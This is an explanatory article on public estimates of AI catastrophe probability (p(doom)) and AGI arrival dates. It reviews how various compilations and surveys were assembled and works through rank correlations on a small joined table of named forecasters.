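# Public statements of AI doom probabilities and AGI dates: what the compiled lists can and cannot show

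## What doom probabilities and AGI dates are, and why people compare them

People who build, study or comment on artificial intelligence often publicly estimate how likely AI is to end in catastrophe and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The probability of catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). AGI is roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Volunteers, campaigners, authors and encyclopedia editors collect these estimates in lists, and readers compare the two to see whether people who expect AGI soon also expect disaster.

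### The two numbers

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Speakers differ over which catastrophe they mean. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Alignment science is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade."

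A p(doom) is a subjective probability, with no past cases to check it against. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a figure of 20% does not mean that doom came about in a fifth of some set of comparable events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Estimates also span nearly the whole possible range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, estimates 99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes the probability is effectively zero. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigated the causes of this disagreement.

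An AGI date is the year by which a person says AGI will or may arrive. Careful forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI exists. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios, had a median of January 2035 as of January 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues moved their medians to dates about a year and a half earlier. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the rough definition above.

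A list that gives only the median year of a forecast leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecast when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of still not having arrived by 2195.

### From in-joke to headline

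The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where AI risk was already a regular subject. Tyler used it to mean the probability of the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it and suggested attention-seeking as one possible reason, writing that "Doom sells." For more than a decade, the term was used mostly by LessWrong's readers and AI researchers.

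That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The following spring the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Asking people for their p(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has put hers at about 15%. By July 2023 Australia's public broadcaster was explaining the question to a general audience in ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). It defined p(doom) broadly, as the likelihood that AI turns on humanity, either of its own volition or because somebody deploys it against people.

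The number returned to the news on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave his figure in response to that post, writing that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He described the risk from existing models as "low". According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, he worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself.

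Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people took Hubinger's either for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, which is roughly what Tyler had long suspected. Part of the trouble was that the figure had reached people who weren't used to it. Inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. People outside took it roughly as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

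Hubinger's sentence gives a probability and a time period, but no AGI date. A remark like that helps in comparing doom probabilities with AGI dates only if the same person has given a date elsewhere. A probability and a date from the same person make a paired statement, and any comparison has to start from these pairs.

### Why the two might go together

The idea being tested is that short timelines, meaning expectations that AGI will arrive soon, go together with high doom estimates. One good reason to expect this is that if AGI comes soon, the world has less time to prepare and to notice and correct failures. The link is also partly arithmetic. Someone who thinks that only AGI could cause the catastrophe cannot give catastrophe within ten years a higher probability than AGI within ten years, so a late AGI date limits their ten-year p(doom).

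Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected a less flattering cause after reading a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were also more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. This seemed backwards to him, since people who think the present plan is failing should be more open to another. He guessed that the experts had first decided how gloomy they were about the climate, then answered each question accordingly.

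He wondered whether the same thing happens in AI safety, and listed nine questions on which people's answers might be correlated. The first was how long it will be until someone develops AGI. Others included how hard it is to teach an AI a system of values and how hard it would be to govern AI research. He admitted that he had no good evidence. He spot-checked a few pairs of answers in an existing survey of machine learning researchers, including the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of extinction through loss of control, and they did not look correlated. But he thought the survey was probably irrelevant because it was sent to machine learning researchers in general, and he suspected the pattern among safety researchers.

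Heninger wanted to test for a general factor of doom using many questions with no obvious connection between them. If he is right about the method, AGI dates and p(doom) are a poor pair to test, because a sensible person might connect them, and a correlation would not show whether mood or reasoning produced it. The reasoned link is also open to dispute. Heninger read Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as thinking that short timelines tend to go with a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress through the most powerful systems with no sudden jump. The argument is that gradual progress makes AI useful for AI research earlier, which brings AGI forward. On that view, an early date comes with a slow takeoff, which is at least some good news, so p(doom) need not rise much.

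Nothing in logic forces the two opinions together, then, and people hold every combination of them.

Kokotajlo is a clear example of someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will be dangerous. In April 2025 he put his p(doom) at 70–80%. A year later he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, on the stated assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

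"Soon and safe" is harder to illustrate from one person's words. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a p(doom) of 0–10% in July 2025, and his company has predicted AGI, or "powerful AI", by early 2027. This is not strictly a paired statement, because the date is the company's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of AGI by then at only around 6%. Mann's range also runs up to one chance in ten, which is "safe" only by comparison with Kokotajlo's estimate.

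Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, is the nearest example of someone who thinks AGI will be late and dangerous. Critics mock people who worry about AI for predicting that AGI is just around the corner. Russell answered that the case for worry "isn't about imminence", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. He did not commit himself to a late date there, but his position is compatible with one, which is enough to show that the combination makes sense. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem.

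Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, holds the late and safe position. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* links him with the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever. He has also said that he is very skeptical of human extinction, though he did not find an incident that killed one or two percent of the population implausible. So he counts as "safe" if doom means extinction, but perhaps not if it means a smaller catastrophe. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, holds a similar position. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US economic growth above 5%, a stand-in for the wide adoption of AGI, is 2055–2060, and he is skeptical of the tendency to expect either utopia or extinction.

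### Compilations and surveys

Four hand-picked people can show that a combination of views exists, but measuring how common it is requires collecting many people's opinions. There are two ways to do this.

A compilation is a list of public remarks that people made for their own reasons and someone else collected afterwards. Hubinger wrote his sentence on X to support a former colleague, and an editor later listed it as ">10%". In a survey, researchers ask a chosen group the same question and record the answers, whether or not those people would otherwise have commented publicly.

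The most important difference between a compilation and a survey is what we know about the people missing from it. If half of the 40 people in a compilation give a p(doom) above 20%, that doesn't show that half the field thinks so, because nobody knows how many researchers would have said 1% but never had occasion to. Survey organizers at least know how many people they asked and how many did not reply. They also fix the wording and the date, whereas people in a compilation answer slightly different questions at different times.

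Surveys have problems too, because their results can depend heavily on whom the organizers invite. Heninger's doubts about using machine learning researchers to learn about safety researchers are a small example. Surveys also tend to be anonymous, so they are little use to someone who wants to know what the head of a particular company thinks. Compilations appeal to readers mainly because they name people.

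### Measuring whether two opinions go together

People usually make the comparison with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely people's order on one measure matches their order on another. As an example, we can rank four invented people by AGI date, earliest first, and by p(doom), lowest first, then subtract each person's p(doom) rank from their AGI date rank.

| Person | AGI date | Date rank | p(doom) | Doom rank | Difference | Squared |
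|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 1 | 60% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2031 | 2 | 70% | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2040 | 3 | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 2060 | 4 | 2% | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18. Spearman's standard formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of people. Here it gives 1 − 108/60, or −0.8.

The minus sign means that people with earlier AGI dates tend to give a higher p(doom), as the idea under test predicts. A positive value would mean that people with later dates tend to give a higher p(doom), and a value near zero would mean there is no consistent tendency. If Ana and Ben swapped their doom figures, the two orders would be exact opposites and the result would be −1.

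Because only the order counts, Ben could raise his estimate from 70% to 99.99% without changing the result. This makes rank correlation suitable for these lists, where a few extreme figures would dominate an ordinary correlation. But in a short list, one person's change of mind can still change the result a lot. If Dev kept his date of 2060 but raised his estimate from 2% to 90%, the correlation would go from −0.8 to +0.4. Ties are also a problem, since many people say 10% or 50%. The short formula is exact only without ties, so the usual method is to give tied people the average of the ranks they share and then compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

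A correlation between AGI dates and p(doom) describes the opinions of the people who gave them. If all four AGI dates were thirty years later and every p(doom) were divided by ten, the rank correlation would still be −0.8, although the four people would expect a very different future. Among real forecasters, a strong negative correlation would not show that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, or that an early arrival makes catastrophe more likely, because they could all be wrong about both numbers and their answers could still have a perfect rank correlation.

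## The compilations and how they were made

People began collecting AGI dates years before they began collecting doom probabilities, and they have mostly kept the two in separate lists. Every compiler has had to decide which remarks to include and how to handle those without a clear number. They decided differently, partly because some wanted to test forecasters and others wanted to win support for a pause in AI development.

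### Lists of AGI dates

The first large list came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI and was then called the Singularity Institute. It commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI, and they found 257, the earliest from the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used these predictions to examine whether experts predict AI better than amateurs.

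This database defined predictions broadly. According to *AI timeline predictions*, Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post on the same data, it included even philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 entries could be treated as dates for human-level AI, and very few of those gave a year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. Some gave a range of years, some reported survey results, and some were really about childlike AI or superintelligence. Armstrong and Sotala gave each of the 95 a single "median" date, partly by judgment. They classed 62 of the predictors as experts and 33 as amateurs, such as journalists and writers, and found that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away.

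A list of dates leaves out people who say "never". In the early decades of computing, many people argued that AI was impossible, and they don't appear on Armstrong's charts because they gave no year. Later skeptics were more likely to say that AI was a century or two away, which can be charted. The charts therefore show very long forecasts becoming more common, but Armstrong pointed out that this is partly because skeptics now phrase their view differently.

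AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the list, with 65 predictions at the last count. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates, survey results recorded as one person's prediction, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, entries that weren't about general AI, and some data that seemed too biased to fix. It also added a few predictions that the first search had missed. The deleted entries are on a separate sheet, most with a reason, so readers can check the decisions.

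The clean-up shortened the list by almost a third but left the median of Armstrong and Sotala's dates at 2030. The mean moved from 2040 to 2046, but a few extreme forecasts largely determine it. Using a different rule to interpret the vague remarks moved the median by three to seven years.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, started her list to check predictions once they fell due. Whenever she sees a prediction about AI, she sets an email reminder for its deadline. *2023 in AI predictions*, her first yearly collection, lists most of that year's reminders in order of deadline and has just over 20 entries. Her 2025 edition has 74 predictions about 2026 and later, plus verdicts on older ones that had fallen due.

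Taylor calls the 2025 edition a convenience sample, meaning that she included predictions she happened to come across. She prefers specific predictions about the near future because she can score them sooner, and nearly three quarters of the 74 have a deadline of 2030 or earlier. When a reader complained that the 2023 edition seemed to focus on short timelines, Taylor replied that she saw long ones as the default view, so they didn't stick out to her. She added two skeptics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to need "centuries" to surpass people at almost all tasks. People who think AGI is far off rarely have a reason to name a year. Taylor searched briefly for a statement by Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, that AGI would not arrive before a particular date, but she found none.

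Taylor quotes vague remarks in full and files each under a year, usually the last one if the remark gives a range. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years off, and Taylor filed the quote under 2045. Armstrong, who took the midpoint of a range, would have recorded it as 2037 or 2038. Other remarks take more guesswork. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, asked whether the last child who would ever be employable at intellectual work had been born in 2016 or in 2020. Taylor filed this under 2034, because a child born in 2016 turns 18 that year and one born in 2020 turns 14.

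These collections mix AGI dates with other predictions, so anyone who wants only the AGI dates has to pick them out. The 2025 edition, for example, includes the director Paul Schrader's guess about the first AI feature film and a forecast about the size of data centers. Predictions can also be filed under the wrong year. Taylor had put one by the research group Forethought under 2035, until a reader pointed out that the decade of rapid progress it described starts when transformative AI arrives, not in 2025. She then replaced the quote.

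### Lists of doom probabilities

The nearest equivalent of the MIRI dataset for doom figures is a public spreadsheet. Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, tried to collect every estimate he could find of the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, whether from AI, pandemics, nuclear war or another cause. He had noticed that people kept citing one informal survey from 2008, and he expected them to rely just as heavily on new estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He hoped that if readers saw many estimates at once, the estimates' influences on them would roughly cancel out.

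Aird included only estimates with a number, but accepted them from sources such as podcasts and blog comments. In May 2020 the main sheet had nine estimates for AI, ranging from 0.05% to 50%. Aird recorded who made each estimate and when, exactly what they were estimating, the figure and the source. He also noted whether he had properly read the source. He converted every figure to a percentage but kept the original form in brackets, so Ord's estimate of total risk over the next century appears as about 17%, followed by "1 in 6".

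Aird's notes show how uncertain some of the figures are. Paul Christiano told his interviewer that he had made up his 10%. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier analyzed other people's AGI dates, is listed at "50, 40, or 33%", from a spoken interview in which he said the number fluctuates a lot. James Fodor gave the lowest figure, 0.05%, in a critical review of the book in which Ord had put the risk at about 10%, so he knew Ord's number when he chose his own. Aird warns that few of the estimates are likely to be very independent. He last updated the database on May 1, 2023, as p(doom) was becoming a common question outside the field, and almost every figure in the newer lists is too recent to be in it.

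One of those newer lists, *List of p(doom) values*, comes from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The list ends with an invitation to join the group. It ranks 22 people, including PauseAI's founder, and four surveyed groups from the highest figure to the lowest. The ranking also includes five better-known dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and a shark attack. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a one-in-six chance of death, comes just above Lina Khan's 15%. Ten pulls come between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance of dying in ten is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%.

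These comparisons make the percentages easier to grasp, but they mix risks over different periods. A game of roulette lasts minutes and the shark figure is a yearly risk, while many people give a p(doom) with no period. PauseAI itself warns that speakers use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* also compares doom figures with other dangers, but first converts the doom figures to yearly risks. If P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the risk in each of the 75 years until then, 1 − P = (1 − p)^75. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. The AI experts in the tournament gave 3%, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is four times the failure risk that Globaia cites as the limit for an existing dam. The formula spreads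 the risk evenly over the years, which someone who expects AGI in the 2030s would hardly do. Globaia leaves a 10% figure from a survey of AI researchers unconverted because that survey set no date.

The table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) listed 39 people on December 5, 2026, more than PauseAI's list. It gives each person's name, picture, figure, occupation and source, and a date for all but nine of the figures. The people range from winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, to a live streamer. The important conditions are in footnotes, so a reader who copies only the percentages into a spreadsheet loses them. For example, the 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, is conditional on someone creating superintelligence, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade.

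People who have talked about the danger but never given a number are the hardest to list. One is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom Wikipedia's table lists at ">0%", with a footnote that the risk is worth researching carefully. This entry is accurate, but nobody can rank it against other people's figures, since almost everyone in the table is above zero.

AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* is much more speculative. It places each person on a scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" and labels each placement as clearly stated, based on a related statement, or the editors' estimate. Fourteen of its 22 placements are the editors' estimates, though the labels let readers exclude them. It places Hassabis at "unlikely", beside a quote in which he says only that people need to be careful with very powerful technologies. It places OpenAI's chief executive,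 Sam Altman, at "very unlikely", but the quote beside his name is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which gives no probability and could just as well suggest that he takes the risk seriously.

Globaia, by contrast, removed every figure it could not trace to the person's own words. It puts people who have spoken without giving a number in a separate band, with what they said, so several prominent people have no dot on the chart. The shape of each marker shows which question the person was answering: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, or whether things will go very badly. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that the person has revised. This is the most careful of the lists for comparing figures.

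Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. They sort people into four groups, from "tractable" to "near-certain", based on how those people reason about whether outside controls on AI would be enough, so two people who both say 20% could be in different groups. Leiss and Smith keep ranges as ranges and flag anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI. They call the flag an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. The groups add information that a bare percentage lacks, but readers have to take more on trust, because a judgment about someone's reasoning is harder to check than a quote.

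Many of the remarks in these lists come from long podcast interviews, and compilers no longer have to listen to them all. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* describes a developer's index of 392 episodes that users can search by meaning instead of exact words. One search found a p(doom) of 90–99% from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Compilers also look at one another's work, and Globaia refers its readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for more figures. A number that appears in two lists may therefore well come from a single interview.

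### The 2019 table of quotes

Only one of the large quote collections has columns for both the expected time of AGI and the future of humanity. A LessWrong user named Dmitry posted it in 2019 as a table of quotes from more than 800 experts. He wrote that he had no relevant education and had started by sorting the quotes from a single show, to see when its experts expected AGI and how likely they thought extinction was. The table's other columns give the expert's name, the year of the remark, the speed of progress after AGI and the source.

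Dmitry copied the quotes with few changes and put his own edits in square brackets. He found it hard to decide who counted as an expert, and he included entrepreneurs, philosophers and science fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke and Vernor Vinge. He didn't convert the quotes into numbers, so he avoided the judgment calls that Armstrong and Sotala had to make, but an entry such as "Machines are very far from being intelligent" can't be ranked by date. He reported that the great majority of the experts gave neither exact dates nor probabilities.

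The table has 800 names, but many of its cells are also blank because few people discuss AGI's arrival and its consequences in the same article or interview. The rows are in order of year, which scatters one person's views across the table. The entries for Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, include a remark about humanity's future from 2010, one about the growth of AI from 2014 and one about the date of AGI from 2018. Pairing the first with the last would combine opinions eight years apart. Dmitry himself found it difficult to draw conclusions from the collection and thought that a respected expert could be found for almost any view.

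### A fixed grid of statements

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, asked people directly in 2023. He felt that arguments about AI on Twitter had become arguments about which tribe people belonged to, and that concrete claims with probabilities would do better. His "AI Views Snapshot" is an image listing about a dozen statements, and people mark how likely they think each one is. Several concern "STEM+ AI", which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. One is that STEM+ AI will exist by 2035, and another is that if anyone builds it, AIs will disempower humanity within ten years.

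A grid like this avoids several faults of quote collecting. Like a survey, it fixes the wording and roughly the date. People give both opinions together, even if they would not have volunteered one of them in an interview. Because they mark the probabilities themselves, no editor has to convert a remark such as "we need to be careful" into a percentage.

The answers still can't be compared directly with ordinary AGI dates and doom figures. The grid gives no median date, but the chance of STEM+ AI by 2035 can rank people just as well, with a higher chance meaning an earlier expected arrival. This reverses the sign of the rank correlation, so it should be positive if short timelines go with high doom estimates. The doom answer is also conditional, giving the chance of disempowerment if STEM+ AI exists. Suppose someone gives 60% to STEM+ AI by 2035 and 30% to disempowerment within ten years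 of its arrival. If the 30% holds whenever the AI arrives, the implied chance of disempowerment by 2045 is at least 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

People can read the same wording differently. Audrey Tang, then a government minister in Taiwan, gave 99% to STEM+ AI existing by 2035 but only 1% to its existing by 2100. When a reader asked whether this was a contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much in the meantime that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. Others asked whether a benevolent AI that took over and created a good world would count as "disempowering" humanity. Another reader pointed out that the statement that the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months combines a question about speed with one about whether the AI shares human aims. In a collection of old quotes, misunderstandings like these usually go unnoticed because the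 people quoted aren't there to explain what they meant.

Linked questions also let people catch their own inconsistencies. In November 2020, another LessWrong post offered clickable questions, including the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, the chance that economic growth speeds up gradually, and the chance of catastrophe with and without a gradual speed-up. If A is catastrophe and B is a gradual speed-up, the four answers should satisfy P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B). One reader intuitively put the chance of catastrophe without a gradual speed-up at 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%. Another commenter objected that the sum leaves out a third possibility, in which AI kills everyone before the economy can grow that fast. Even so, a single p(doom) from an interview cannot be checked this way.

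A reader made a spreadsheet version of Bensinger's grid where people could record and compare their answers, and planned to add answers already posted on X and in forum comments, but the grid did not become a lasting register. The people who filled it in were also self-selected, and most had found it on Twitter or LessWrong. Taylor's 2023 collection lists many of their answers on STEM+ AI as a single entry under 2035, attributed only to "multiple people" and without doom figures.

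### Pairing people across lists

| List | What it holds | AGI dates | Doom figures | A remark with no clear number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI dataset, cleaned by AI Impacts | 65 predictions | Yes | No | Becomes a date by judgment |
| 2025 collection by jessicata | 74 predictions for 2026 or later | Yes, among other forecasts | Occasionally, in quotes | Stays as a quote, filed under a year |
| Database by Aird | Nine AI estimates in May 2020; last update May 2023 | No | Yes | Stays out |
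| PauseAI | 22 people and four surveyed groups | No | Yes | May get a short note beside the figure |
| Wikipedia | 39 people in December 2026 | Only in a footnote | Yes | May appear as ">0%" |
| AI Opinions | 22 entries on extinction | No | As phrases | Gets an editors' estimate |
| Simon Fraser University | Figures grouped by reasoning | No | Yes, ranges included | Not specified |
| Globaia | People, surveys and safety limits | No | Yes | Goes in a separate band |
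| Dmitry's table, 2019 | More than 800 experts | Mostly vague | Mostly vague | Stays as a quote |
| Bensinger's grid, 2023 | About a dozen statements per person | As chances by 2035 and 2100 | As conditional chances | Does not arise |

No maintained list seems to give both a p(doom) and an AGI date for each named person. Aird could have started one when a reader offered him a forecast of when human-level AGI would arrive, in the comments under *Database of existential risk estimates*. He left it out because it wasn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But he thought a similar spreadsheet for AGI dates would be valuable, and he asked AI Impacts whether it would let readers suggest additions to its dataset.

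Most pairings therefore come from joining two separate lists by name. Only 12 of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table also have a prediction in Taylor's 2025 collection, and not all of those predictions are AGI dates. The journalist Kevin Roose, for example, predicted that a company would *claim* to have built AGI by 2027. Yudkowsky's entry is a partly joking remark about how long humanity has left.

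The result can also depend on which list supplies the date. The blogger Scott Alexander is on PauseAI's list for his p(doom). Taylor quotes him as expecting AI to be able to replace more than half of humans within five years, and lists this under 2030. But after someone misinterpreted his views, Alexander wrote them down in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gives a median date of 2034. The two dates are compatible because they refer to different milestones, but a joined table can include only one of them.

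The two statements in a pair may also have been made years apart. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Wikipedia's table gives his p(doom) as roughly 5–50%, a figure from a written interview in May 2011. The table dates it to May 2025, which is when an editor looked it up, so the two statements appear to be from the same year.

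Pairs of doom probabilities and AGI dates are more reliable when both come from a single conversation, and the lists contain a few such pairs that are easy to miss. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put his p(doom) at 20% in July 2023. According to a footnote in Wikipedia's table, he based that figure partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, which implies a median date of about 2033.

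## What correlation the paired statements give

Pairs like Bengio's are too rare to correlate, so the next best option is to match the doom figures in Wikipedia's table with the dates in Taylor's 2025 collection. Nine people have a usable number in both. Among these nine, people with later dates tend to give higher doom figures (rank correlation about +0.62), contrary to the common belief.

This result is easy to overturn. Adding one prominent skeptic, Yann LeCun, cuts the correlation to +0.17, and taking the dates from another published list makes it strongly negative.

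### The joined table

The calculation uses the midpoint of any probability range, so Elon Musk's 10–20% becomes 15%. For dates, it uses the year under which Taylor filed each person's remark, although the remarks don't all describe the same milestone. Twelve people appear in both lists, but the calculation leaves out three for now. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are excluded because their doom figure is only ">0%", and Eliezer Yudkowsky because his date comes from a half-joking remark.

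The remaining nine include Emad Mostaque, who co-founded Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They also include Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher; David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns on AI risk; and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI.

| Person | AGI date | Date rank | p(doom) | Doom rank | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
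| Musk | 2026 | 1.5 | 15% | 2 | 10.5 |
| Mostaque | 2026 | 1.5 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Roose | 2027 | 3 | 10% | 1 | 8 |
| Legg | 2028 | 5 | 27.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Amodei | 2028 | 5 | 17.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Critch | 2028 | 5 | 85% | 9 | 0 |
| Krueger | 2030 | 7 | 75% | 7.5 | 5 |
| Mowshowitz | 2031 | 8 | 70% | 6 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo | 2035 | 9 | 75% | 7.5 | 10 |

Because several people tie, this calculation uses the ordinary correlation of the ranks. The last column shows the product of each person's two ranks after subtracting the average rank, 5, from each. For Musk this is (1.5 − 5) × (2 − 5), or 10.5. A positive product means that the person gave a relatively early date and a relatively low doom probability, or a relatively late date and a relatively high probability. The products add up to 36.5. The squared distances from 5 add up to 57.5 for the date ranks and 59.5 for the doom ranks, so the correlation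 is 36.5 / √(57.5 × 59.5), or 0.62.

Even without the arithmetic, the pattern is visible. The three people with dates before 2028 give doom probabilities of 50% or less, and the three with dates after 2028 give 70% or more. The three at 2028 add nothing to the total because they are in the middle of the date order. Critch and Amodei give the same year, but their doom probabilities are 67.5 percentage points apart. Legg also stated his doom probability long before he stated his date.

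Kokotajlo has the latest date in the table, 2035, although he expects AGI soon. In the remark Taylor collected, he expects strong AGI in the next five to ten years, and she filed it under the last year of that range. Replacing 2035 with 2028, the year of his more recent median date for an automated coder, lowers the correlation only to 0.56, and leaving him out lowers it only to 0.58.

A bigger problem is that all nine dates fall between 2026 and 2035, so by most people's standards, everyone in the table expects AGI soon. The common belief is largely about how these people differ from those who think AGI is several decades away, none of whom are in the table. At most, the table can show whether someone who says 2031 is more worried than someone who says 2027.

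### What nine people can support

A standard way to get a rough margin of error is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here is 0.73. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine people, so going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.07 to 1.53. Converted back to correlations, that is a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.9. The method is only approximate for ranks and for so few people, but a more exact one would still give a wide interval. Randomly shuffling the nine doom figures among the nine people would produce a correlation at least this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time.

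So the nine pairs are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong positive one. They count against a strong negative correlation only if the nine people are like a random draw from some larger group, which they are not. They are the people both Taylor and Wikipedia's editors happened to notice, and the interval does not account for that.

When any one of the nine people is removed, the correlation stays between 0.54 (without Musk) and 0.73 (without Critch). This makes the result look more robust than it is, because the check only tests whether the result depends on one of those nine, not how adding people missing from the table would change it.

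The make-up of the group may explain why the rank correlation between date and p(doom) is positive (+0.58) across all eight people. Musk, Mostaque, Legg and Amodei have all co-founded companies that build AI. Their dates run from 2026 to 2028, and none of them gives a p(doom) above 50%. Critch, Krueger, Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo are known largely for their work or writing on AI risk. Their dates run from 2028 to 2035, and their p(doom) figures from 70% to 85%. The correlation is exactly zero among the four founders and −0.63 among the other four, which is in line with the common belief.

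This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. Groups of four are far too small to establish that safety researchers with earlier dates are more worried. But the example suggests that the +0.62 mostly reflects a difference between founders and people who work on risk. Founders in this table give earlier dates and lower doom figures, but that is little evidence about whether an individual who brought their AGI date forward would become less worried.

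### Adding people to the table

Yudkowsky is the easiest person to add, since he is already in both lists. His p(doom) is above 95%, and Taylor filed his remark under 2030. Adding him at that date gives a correlation of 0.63, almost the same as before. But in the remark he jokes that five whole years until the end of humanity is a lot of time, and Taylor notes that a follow-up suggests he expects superintelligence sooner. If his date is instead 2026, the same as Musk's and Mostaque's, the correlation falls to 0.26.

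Two other people have a doom figure in Wikipedia's table and a date from elsewhere. Benjamin Mann's 0–10% can be paired with 2027, the year under which Taylor filed a prediction by Mann's company, Anthropic. This combines a low p(doom) with an early date and raises the correlation slightly, to 0.64. Bengio's pair, 20% and 2033, combines a fairly low p(doom) with a fairly late date, and adding him to the nine lowers the correlation to 0.48.

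The correlation can depend heavily on people who decline to give a number, such as Altman and Hassabis. Their most relevant entries in Taylor's collection are under 2029 and 2030. The correlation would be 0.26 if both had a lower p(doom) than everyone else in the table and 0.62 if both had a higher one, and ">0%" is consistent with either.

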